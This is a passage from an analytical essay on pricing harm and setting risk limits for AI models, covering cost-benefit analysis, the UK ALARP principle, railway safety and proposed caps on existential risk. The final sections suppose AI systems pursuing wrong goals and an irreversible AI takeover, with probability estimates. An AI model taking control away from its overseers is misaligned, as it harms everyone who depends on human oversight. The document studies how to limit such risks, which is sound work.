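With A = 10, the knee is at about 7 harms, where the model completes 70% of useful requests. If the developer plots the same results in thousands of requests per million, A becomes 100, and the knee moves to about 71 harms and 93% of requests. If it plots them as fractions, the knee is at 0.07 harms, and the model completes less than a quarter of useful requests. If it plots harm on a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

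One way round this is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and choose the setting furthest above it. The choice no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on where the curve starts and ends. In the example table, which runs from 1 harm to 20, this method gives the setting with 5 harms. If the curve starts with the model switched off, it gives the setting with 2.

Choosing the knee this way is equivalent to valuing each harm at the slope of the straight line, about £4,500 in the first graph and £24,000 in the second. The regulator has still put a price on harm, and that price depends on which settings the developer happened to plot.

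Even so, a sharp kink can make it easier to agree on a limit. The earlier example of a strict filter on one dangerous subject had such a kink at 3.8 harms. At 50p a request, tightening the limit to that point costs £31 per harm prevented, and tightening it further costs £27,500 per harm prevented. Anyone who values preventing a harm at between £31 and £27,500 should therefore choose the same limit. If each harm were a death, the kink would be irrelevant, since most people would value preventing a death at far more than £27,500.

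### What a harm is worth

For some harms, part of the value is recorded. Banks record how much money a fraud victim loses, but not the hours spent sorting it out, the worry, or the loss of trust among people who only heard about the fraud.

Deaths have no such record, so analysts usually look at what people will pay to avoid small risks. Heinzerling and Ackerman, who criticize the practice, give the arithmetic in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002). If people will each pay $6.30 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, a million of them will together pay $6.3 million to prevent one death on average. This total is called the value of a statistical life. If each harm in the example were a death, a value near this would mean keeping the model switched off unless a request were worth far more than 50p.

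Analysts often derive such figures from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, then apply them to quite different risks. Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, gives the example of a US standard for arsenic in drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued lives using male workers' pay for the risk of fatal accidents, although it could have looked at what people pay for bottled water. Heinzerling and Ackerman report that in the same arsenic analysis, the EPA had no estimate for non-fatal bladder cancer and used the value for chronic bronchitis instead. An AI regulator could easily make a similar substitution, such as using the average loss from bank fraud to value the harm of blackmail with fabricated pictures.

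Court awards are another possible source. They concern actual injuries, which makes them more concrete than survey answers about tiny risks. But they often depend heavily on lost earnings, so they can be low when the victim is retired or badly paid. They also leave out everyone who never sues, and many victims of AI misuse would struggle to prove that a model was involved.

All these methods work best for effects that are easy to count. Hansson warns that cost-benefit analysis tends to leave out effects that analysts can describe only in words, such as social isolation or tension between social groups. This biases the comparison when such effects make up most of the harm on one side. An AI developer knows how many requests it completes and what customers pay, but nobody has a comparable figure for a gradual loss of trust in photographs.

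Estimates of the value of capability can be incomplete too. Maritime regulators have estimated how much an activity must benefit society to outweigh the risk of one death, using airlines' revenues to measure the benefits of flying. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, including fundamental scientific advances. The £0.50 in the example therefore needs as much scrutiny as the £5,000.

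Heinzerling and Ackerman make the deeper objection that if a life has infinite or immeasurable value, then so does a millionth of a life, and $6.30 can't be the right price for the risk. Their argument seems too strong, because people accept risks of that size for small conveniences, and a government that took it literally would spend its whole budget on the first danger it found. Hansson, who is also critical of cost-benefit analysis, replies that the value of a life is the amount that society does pay, or ought to pay, to save one, not a price at which anyone may buy the right to kill. He adds that major social decisions always involve comparing things that seem incomparable, and that putting money values on them makes this visible.

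### Spending where safety is cheapest

Marginal costs are useful even when people can't agree on what a harm is worth. Making the slopes equal across types of task gives users more value for the same total harm, and can also reduce harm with no loss of value. Suppose a developer gives up 90p of value for each £1 of fraud that its safeguards prevent, and 10p for each £1 of damage from hacking. Allowing another £1 million of fraud would gain £900,000 of value. Giving up that £900,000 to prevent hacking would avoid £9 million of damage, if the 10p rate held that far.

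This argument needs only relative values. If one harm of type i is dᵢ times as bad as some reference harm, the developer should adjust its safeguards until

V₁′/d₁ = V₂′/d₂ = …

Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless and someone who thinks they are too timid can both accept this condition, provided they agree on how the harms compare.

Separate limits for each hazard can prevent an operator from concentrating on whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches once had three limits of 30 in a million, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. They wanted to simplify licensing, but the change also gave operators this flexibility. AI developers mostly have separate capability thresholds for each area, and Koessler and colleagues warn that these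 may unintentionally correspond to different levels of risk. Estimating the risks in common units would reveal any differences, even without a formal limit.

The best-known evidence of inconsistent safety spending comes from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. For *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues collected published cost estimates for 587 American measures that reduce the risk of early death. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

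In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and Graham estimated how many lives were lost because of this pattern. For 185 measures with national figures, they estimated how widely each was used. By their calculation, the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life, and roughly 60,000 more lives a year than the actual spending did. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives and been $31.1 billion better off. The saving can exceed the spending because some measures save more money than they cost.

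In *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tengs gives an example of moving money from one life-saving measure to another. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost about $5.4 million per year of life saved, so taking $45,000 a year from them would lose about three days of life. The same sum would pay for sickle cell screening for the fifth of black newborns who were not being tested, saving 192 years of life.

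Tengs did not treat this as a way to set the total budget. The best use of $21.4 billion would include measures that cost up to about $600,000 per year of life saved. A country willing to pay only $100,000 should spend less in total, and we cannot tell from the cost data which figure is right. The average cost at the time was about $37,000, which looks like good value even though the same money could have saved twice as many years of life.

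Other researchers and politicians widely cited the figure of 60,000 lives, and Graham called the deaths "statistical murder". *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) found serious problems with the figure. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental controls, and the EPA had implemented only 11 of those. Tengs and Graham nevertheless treated at least 59 of the other 79 as partly or fully in use, so their calculation may have reallocated money that nobody was spending. It also listed some controls more than once, and those on phosphorus plants appeared five times.

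Tengs and Graham also measured benefits in a way that made environmental rules look less cost-effective. They left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and they discounted future years of life by 5% a year. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as less than a quarter of preventing one today. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits, at which the same death would count as almost two-thirds. Toxic substances often cause cancer decades after exposure, so the discount rate greatly affects how cost-effective it looks to control them.

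In her *Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs maintained that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save additional lives. Experts had told her team that some firms were using the controls voluntarily. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Heinzerling objected that the team still had not disclosed which controls these were or how widely it had assumed firms were using them. Without that information, outsiders can't correct the figure of 60,000 or safely rely on it. She also found that less than 2% of the total gain could come from reallocating money among the EPA's own rules, while more than half was in medicine. The study therefore gave little support to the politicians who used it to attack environmental regulation.

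The case for comparing marginal costs does not depend on the 60,000 figure. If a safeguard that costs a few hundred dollars per year of life saved is missing while one that costs millions is in use, it is worth asking why. But moving money from one safeguard to another helps only if the money reaches the second one. An AI developer that relaxes an expensive biology filter and promises to spend the savings on monitoring for cyberattacks has made the world less safe until it improves the monitoring. Heinzerling also asks why the money should come from other safety measures rather than from something like farm subsidies. A developer could likewise pay for a cheap safeguard out of its marketing budget and keep the biology filter unchanged.

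Hansson doubts that governments should equalise the cost of saving a life across every policy area. Doing so would require a lot of central coordination, and there can be good reasons to pay more sometimes, for example to protect children or people who can't avoid a risk. Coordination is much easier within one AI company, which controls all its own safeguards. The company can include legitimate differences between harms in the weights dᵢ, as long as it publishes the weights before it knows which safeguards they will favour. Otherwise it could adjust the weights afterwards to justify almost any pattern of spending.

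### Who gains and who bears the risk

The decision rule adds up everyone's gains and subtracts everyone's losses. In the example, a limit of 5 harms leaves a surplus of £445,000 per million requests. But users get the £470,000 of value, while five people who may never have used the model suffer the £25,000 of damage. Hansson points out that a benefit to one person does not necessarily cancel out a harm to another, even if the benefit is larger.

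Hansson describes a stricter test, under which a policy must leave each affected person better off on balance. The result depends on when a regulator applies it. After the fraud, no limit above zero would pass, because the five victims have clearly lost. Beforehand, someone with a one-in-10,000 chance of losing £5,000 has an expected loss of 50p, and cheaper or better services might easily make up for that. The limit would still fail if anyone exposed to the risk got no benefit from AI.

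Compensation can partly meet this objection. Paying the five victims in full would take about 5% of the value that users receive, so a levy on developers could cover it. But either the victims would have to know that a model was involved, or a fund would have to pay without proof. Compensation also works only for losses that money can repair, which excludes deaths.

Valuing harm by willingness to pay also gives less weight to harm suffered by poorer people, because they can pay less. If fraudsters switched from victims in a rich country to the same number in a poor one, the measured damage would fall even if the victims suffered more. Analysts can adjust for income, as Hansson notes, and a regulator of a product used worldwide would have good reason to require that adjustment.

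Consent also affects how people judge a risk. Heinzerling and Ackerman compare a day's skiing, a day's construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water at the old US limit for arsenic. Each carries a risk of death of somewhat less than one in a million. Skiers choose their risk freely, construction workers may have few alternatives, and people who drink contaminated tap water have not agreed to the risk at all. Heinzerling and Ackerman conclude that the water deserves the highest priority. By the same reasoning, a regulator should give more weight to a stranger defrauded by a criminal using an AI model than to a user who knowingly follows the model's risky investment advice.

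Relying only on individual consent would let one person block any product that creates the slightest risk for others, so a collective decision is more workable. Heinzerling and Ackerman cite students who, as citizens, opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness, but would have skied there as customers if someone had built it. Similarly, what people pay for an AI subscription doesn't show what risk limit they would vote for. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds, and better incentives, since much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

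According to Hansson, defenders of cost-benefit analysis have two standard replies. One is that analysts can put a price on inequality and include it in the total, though he observes that people mention such analyses much more often than they carry them out. The other is that the calculation covers only part of a decision, and that fairness should be discussed separately. Similarly, the HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is low enough, or as a reason to undermine established good practice.

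Defenders of cost-benefit analysis also argue that the alternatives are worse. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham argues from his time overseeing regulation in the White House from 2001 to 2006 that cost-benefit analysis helped to protect and advance valuable safety rules, especially in a pro-business administration. *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2001) observes that economic methods can support environmental causes, for example by showing that conservation is extremely cost-effective, and that critics often blame the methods for mistakes in how people use them. In *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, a reply to Heinzerling, Donohue stresses that tens of thousands of lives depend on whether governments allocate safety spending wisely.

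These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they do not show that the total alone should determine the threshold. A regulator can use the marginal rule and still set a separate limit on the risk to any one group. Suppose the model in the example handles a billion requests a year, so that a limit of 5 harms per million allows 5,000 frauds. Each person's annual risk is 1 in 10,000 if the frauds are spread evenly over 50 million people, but 1 in 100 if they are concentrated on 500,000 elderly people.

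The regulator might decide that no group should face a yearly risk above 1 in 200. The loosest tested setting that complies is 2 harms per million, which gives the elderly group a risk of 1 in 250. With each harm valued at £5,000, tightening the setting from 5 harms per million to 2 reduces the overall surplus by £15 million a year. The regulator would have to defend that loss in public. The developer would have a reason to look for a cheaper way to comply, such as a stricter filter on requests that target older people.

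## How ALARP weighs cost against risk

British safety law already weighs cost against risk, up to a fixed limit on the risk to any one person. Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Above the limit, cost does not justify failing to reduce the risk.

### The legal test

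The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner's death. The judges had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in the mine. As HSE recounts, Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. Parliament used the words "reasonably practicable" again in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which still governs British workplaces.

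HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that, unlike an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, the law presumes that an employer will take a safety measure. To avoid taking it, the employer has to show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate if it only saved five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. In less obvious cases, an employer with weak evidence of gross disproportion has to take the measure.

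### Three regions of risk

HSE built a wider framework around this test after the inspector of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) separates tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk if they are content to take it more or less as it is, but tolerate one if they put up with it for some benefit and expect somebody to control it and reduce it further where possible.

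HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applies the framework to industrial hazards generally and divides risks into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in exceptional cases |
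| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE added the ceiling because cost-benefit analysis alone puts no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently profitable factory could justify almost any danger to its neighbours. A ceiling alone would let an operator just below it ignore a very cheap improvement. The floor mainly saves inspectors' time, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies below it.

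In practice the ceiling rarely matters. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the ceiling for workers, so almost all the pressure to improve came from the ALARP test and from public concern. HSE can also act on risks below the floor. Gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding simple safety checks.

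HSE has a separate limit for disasters. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this limit from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from industrial installations just tolerable after improvements. For 50 deaths, Hong Kong's formula allows one accident in 50,000 years and the Dutch formula one in 2.5 million, so the British limit is the most lenient of the three. But an operator who meets it still has to make every further risk reduction that passes the ALARP test.

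### Tilting the scale

The ALARP test changes the earlier decision rule, under which a regulator stops tightening when the value lost equals the damage avoided. If k is the disproportion factor, the regulator now tightens the limit until

V′(h) = k · D′(h), with h never above the ceiling

With k = 1, this is the untilted rule. In the running example, where each harm does £5,000 of damage, that rule gave a threshold of 5 harms per million requests. Tightening the threshold from 5 to 2 loses £10,000 of value per harm avoided, and tightening it from 2 to 1 loses £40,000. If k is 3, the developer must give up as much as £15,000 to avoid a harm, so the threshold moves to 2. If k is 10, that amount rises to £50,000, and the threshold moves to 1.

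Any k between 2 and 8 gives the same threshold of 2, so the regulator need not choose k very precisely. The tilt reduces the overall surplus by the regulator's own valuation. Moving from 5 harms to 2 reduces it by £15,000 per million requests, and moving to 1 reduces it by £50,000. A ceiling can also override the calculation. If the regulator had declared more than 4 harms per million intolerable, the 5-harm setting would be ruled out even with k = 1.

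HSE has no formula for k and expects operators to argue for a figure case by case, but its inspectors use rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from the figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. For other major hazards, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, when a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 when it is close to unacceptable. The factor therefore falls as an operator makes a site safer. HSE sees the higher factors for higher risks partly as compensation for imprecise estimates, because errors lead to more deaths when the risk is high.

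The formula applies to each step separately, whereas HSE tells inspectors to compare every option with the present situation and to require the safest one that is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose the developer in the example currently allows 20 harms. Moving straight to 1 would lose £85,000 of value and avoid 19 harms, at about £4,500 each, which passes even without a disproportion factor. The last of those harms costs £40,000 to avoid, but the cheap early reductions bring down the average. A developer who already allowed only 5 harms would lose £17,500 per harm by moving to 1, and could refuse under a factor of 3. Checking each step separately avoids setting different limits for two companies with identical models because one started with weaker safeguards.

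### A chemical plant

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE values each death prevented at £1,336,800 and each injury at between £300 and £207,200, in 2003 prices, so the explosion would do about £37 million of harm. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The benefit of eliminating the risk is therefore

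£37,134,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 ≈ £9,283

HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

The sum is only £93,000, even though the explosion could kill 20 people, because the explosion has just a 1-in-4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life. The sum therefore depends on that estimate, and HSE's inspectors accept that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true probability were ten times higher, the company might have to spend £930,000.

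HSE deals with this by requiring a margin. Suppose a company rejects a £200,000 measure because it costs 21.5 times the benefit. That is a little more than twice the factor of 10, but some of the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three. HSE would not find the case compelling unless the company had already used cautious figures. With ordinary best estimates, the measure would have to cost more than about £280,000 before the company could confidently rule it out.

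### What the analysis can't justify

HSE restricts what a company can do with such a calculation:

- It can't justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering.
- It can't override a specific legal duty.
- It can't excuse a company from following relevant good practice, unless the company's alternative is unequivocally at least as effective.

The restriction on good practice has the widest effect, because HSE makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with recognised good practice. Whoever established the practice has already considered costs and risks, so the company need not do so again. However, a practice may be inadequate even if every company follows it, and a stricter standard at a few companies doesn't become compulsory for the rest until HSE has evaluated it.

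HSE also limits what counts as a cost. A company must subtract any savings the measure brings, such as avoided damage to its plant, and can't base the cost on a more luxurious version than safety requires. It also can't argue that it is unable to afford the measure, because HSE wants the same standard for rich and poor companies.

HSE counts only the costs that fall on the company, not those that fall on the public, which would be awkward for AI. In the running example, a useful request is worth 50p to the people who benefit from it. If the developer earns only 10p of that, tightening the threshold from 5 harms to 2 would cost the developer £2,000 per harm prevented, and tightening it from 2 to 1 would cost £8,000. The threshold would be 2 even without a tilt, and a tilt by a factor of 3 would move it to 1. A regulator who copied HSE's accounting would ignore most of what honest users lose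 when a filter blocks them. It would be better to count their losses in full and choose the tilt openly.

### An AI system that inspects welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies ALARP to an image classifier trained to find defects in X-ray pictures of welds, a much narrower job than a chatbot's. The paper, by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and HSE, compares three ways of inspecting a weld: an inspector examines every picture, the classifier works alone, or the classifier passes a weld to an inspector whenever it reports a crack or a lack of penetration, meaning that the weld metal does not go deep enough.

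An inspection costs £350 and a repair costs between £500 and £3,000. If nobody repairs a weld that lacks penetration, it may fail, which costs nearly £100,000 on average. Failures from cracks cost half as much, and those from porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) cost a tenth as much. The expected cost of a weld depends on its true condition.

| True condition | Inspector | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
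|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, because the inspector catches some false alarms before anyone pays for a needless repair. The inspector alone is cheapest for every kind of defect. The hybrid does badly on defects because the inspector never sees a defective weld that the classifier has passed as sound. Sorting AI requests by risk has the same weakness.

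The best choice therefore depends on how common defects are. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld and loses about £1,666 on each defective one, so it is cheaper overall when more than 84.5% of welds are sound. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that inspectors never make mistakes. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it means the classifier is compared with the best possible inspectors.

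In testing, the classifier recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration. Sixty successes don't rule out a future miss, so the statistical model still gives about a 1-in-64 chance of one, which adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld. Without that doubt, the classifier would be a better choice than the inspector. More testing could reduce the doubt, and Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that it would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 such welds. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the decision.

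Although part of the team works for HSE, the study uses no disproportion factor. It treats the risk from the classifier as ALARP once further checking would cost more than it is worth. With the study's inputs, tripling the cost of failures would raise the share of welds that must be sound for the hybrid to be the better choice from 84.5% to about 94%. A construction company with 90% sound welds would then have to pay an inspector to check every weld.

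### Automatic Train Protection

In the late 1980s British Rail, the nationalised train operator, intended to fit its whole network with Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which applies the brakes if a train is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead. By 1994 trials had shown that the system worked but was very expensive. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) puts the cost over 20 years at £482 million in present value, about 8.5 times the benefits of £57 million. British Rail estimated a net cash cost of about £759 million, according to Hansard (1996), the official report of Parliament.

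The ratio of 8.5 lies between the factors of 3 and 10 that HSE's nuclear inspectors use, so whether ATP's cost was grossly disproportionate depends on which factor applies. It also depends on how the savings are counted. Only £25 million of the benefits came from preventing deaths and injuries, and the other £32 million came from avoiding damage and disruption. HSE's checklist would subtract the £32 million from the cost, which gives £450 million for £25 million of safety, a ratio of 18. On that basis, ATP's cost was grossly disproportionate even with a factor of 10.

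The government's safety advisers concluded that ATP was not reasonably practicable and that other investments would save more lives for the money. In March 1995 the transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). He decided against fitting ATP throughout the network, but the railways were to develop a less comprehensive system.

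Two disasters followed, at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* puts the death tolls at seven and 31. In both cases a train had passed a red signal. The Southall train had ATP, but Railway Gazette reported that the system was not switched on.

The government had changed its mind before Ladbroke Grove. Ministers laid regulations before Parliament on 10 August 1999, two months before the crash (Hansard, 2000). These required a simpler system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which stops trains that approach a red signal too fast but doesn't supervise them continuously. After Ladbroke Grove, the government commissioned a review of train protection, and the inquiries into both crashes examined the subject again.

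TPWS did not pass an ordinary cost-benefit test either. Evans estimates that it cost £550 million for £99 million of benefits, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 5.6, or about 8.6 if avoided damage counts as a saving. By making it compulsory, Parliament avoided the question of whether it was reasonably practicable. The system seems to have worked. By early 2012, about eight years after its installation, Britain had not had another fatal accident of the kind that ATP would have prevented.

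The crashes don't prove that the 1995 decision was wrong. At the value used in the original appraisal, 38 deaths come to about £30 million. That is more than the £25 million of casualties that ATP was supposed to prevent in 20 years, so the forecast may have been too low, but it is still only a sixteenth of the cost. Evans describes three sets of studies in which researchers asked the public about valuing deaths in large accidents more highly, and none found a case for it, though people may reasonably think that a death in a train crash deserves more weight than the appraisal gave it. The studies also don't support one of HSE's reasons for a larger disproportion factor, which is its belief that society has a greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

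### Is the tilt out of date?

Evans argues that gross disproportion made sense in 1949 because the courts had no proper valuation of a life. The miner's widow in the Edwards case received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. A company that multiplies the modern figure by a disproportion factor may be correcting twice for the same problem.

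The formula always multiplies the damage from each harm by the factor k, so a harm valued at £5,000 with a factor of 3 gives the same threshold as one valued at £15,000 with no factor. A regulator who has already included distress, lost trust and other neglected harms in the valuation therefore needs a separate reason to set k above 1, such as uncertainty or the fact that the victims did not choose the risk.

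Some judges and officials have also criticized the test. In *Baker v Quantum* in 2011, a judge in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the Act, according to *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025). *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a government review by the economist John Fingleton, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same wording. The government accepted all the recommendations in March 2026, according to *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026). But at the end of September, some key clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late, as *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports.

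Fingleton's evidence is mostly about how the nuclear industry applies ALARP. For members of the public, the regulator's floor of a one-in-a-million risk is equivalent to 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives, mainly from nature and medicine. Inspectors are supposed to stop asking for further reductions at the floor, but companies treat it as a target. Good practice also tends to become stricter with each new plant, even if the risk has not changed. One reactor designer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

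Companies accept such measures partly because adding a safeguard is often easier than arguing with the regulator. They also rarely measure what the safeguards cost. Fingleton found that nuclear operators routinely calculate how much a measure reduces risk but make little use of cost-benefit analysis, and he wants them to use it more. His task was to speed up nuclear construction without compromising safety, so he was looking for excessive caution and might have missed cases of too little caution. Still, ALARP compares cost with risk, so it can't work well if people measure only the risk.

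Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", after 50 years. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told him that the principle was a fair idea, but that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter precautions and that people disagreed about what was reasonable.

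### ALARP and frontier AI

ALARP would make OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks more definite. The company would have to list the further safeguards it could add and show that the cost of each one it rejected was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A shortage of money would not justify rejecting a safeguard. When a safeguard became much cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did between 2025 and 2026, a developer that had reasonably rejected it earlier might have to adopt it.

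The biggest practical difficulty is the lack of settled good practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that car makers can follow an established international safety standard, while frontier AI developers have nothing comparable. Where a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE tells its staff to compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles. A chemical company does this for its hardest decisions, but an AI developer would have to do it for nearly all of its decisions and would need a measured safety-capability curve each time.

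A developer could weigh cost against risk this way for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes have no accident record from which to estimate their frequency. Suppose two teams of experts estimate the chance that a model helps someone cause a disaster that would do £10 billion of harm. One team puts it at 1 in 1,000 a year and the other at 1 in a million. Eliminating the risk is worth £10 million a year on the first estimate and £10,000 on the second. A disproportion factor of 10 multiplies both figures by 10, so they still differ by a factor of 1,000.

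HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to believe serious harm could occur and the science is too uncertain to rule out a safety measure on grounds of cost. Its inspectors then expect the operator to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. This would be a sensible default for AI developers too, particularly for low-cost safeguards such as monitoring more of their own training runs. It helps much less with a six-month delay or a decision not to release a model, because people disagree about whether those look reasonable at first sight.

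People also disagree about which harms to include and how severe they must be. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential proposal for AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) defines catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Another proposal is broader. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. Without answers, a regulator can't draw the line between tolerable and unacceptable risks.

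Feakins and colleagues nevertheless recommend ALARP for AI safety cases. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the risk seems infinite, and no developer could call the model safe. They argue that ALARP would still let the person responsible for the risk release the model if they decided that reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

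This doesn't follow if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the probability would then have an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to keep the model switched off. Avoiding that conclusion requires putting a finite value on the catastrophe. Even that may not be enough, because HSE also holds that some consequences are too extreme to allow at any probability. A regulator who put human extinction in that category would place the model above the ceiling, where the cost of safety doesn't count.

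## Applying the method to catastrophic risk

A developer can count frauds, but it can't measure how often each safeguard prevents an AI takeover, because such a catastrophe may happen only once. Developers therefore have to use models and judgement to estimate both the risk at each level of safety and the value of avoiding the catastrophe. The marginal cost calculation still works the same way, and several economists and forecasters have tried it, but most of their inputs are guesses.

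### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is λ, the world gets through a short interval Δt with probability 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these probabilities over many short intervals gives e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore

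P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The gap between cumulative hazard and probability widens as the risk grows. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and a 75% probability to 1.39.

If companies cause catastrophes independently, their hazards add up, unlike their probabilities. A developer with an 80% chance of causing a disaster has a cumulative hazard of 1.61. Three such developers have a combined hazard of 4.83, which gives the 99.2% figure mentioned earlier for the chance of at least one disaster. A regulator can therefore limit the industry's total hazard and divide that limit among the companies, much as governments do with emissions.

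The formula also affects the marginal cost of safety, because a given safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe less when the remaining risk is high. Removing a small amount of hazard ΔH lowers that probability by about e^(−H)ΔH. Reducing the cumulative hazard from 0.1 to zero removes 9.5 percentage points of risk, while reducing it from 1.39 to 1.29 removes only 2.6. A company with reckless competitors could therefore truthfully claim that its safeguards were poor value per percentage point of risk removed. If a regulator instead compares safeguards by the hazard they remove, the competitors' behaviour doesn't affect the comparison.

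### A cap of 1% a month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a numerical limit on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways for the US government to slow AI development. The government could order a temporary pause, reserve most of each company's compute for customers and safety research, stop companies from using their newest models for AI research, or limit existential risk directly, for example to 1% per company per month. The group considers the last option ideal if a government could carry it out competently.

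Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's plans for a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company complied. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from a single irreversible failure.

The 1% comes from a worked example. It starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the risk limit in place, the chance falls to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The post does not show how this leads to 1%, but with three frontier companies the calculation is easy to reconstruct:

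−ln(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.51

0.51 / (3 × 18) ≈ 0.0095

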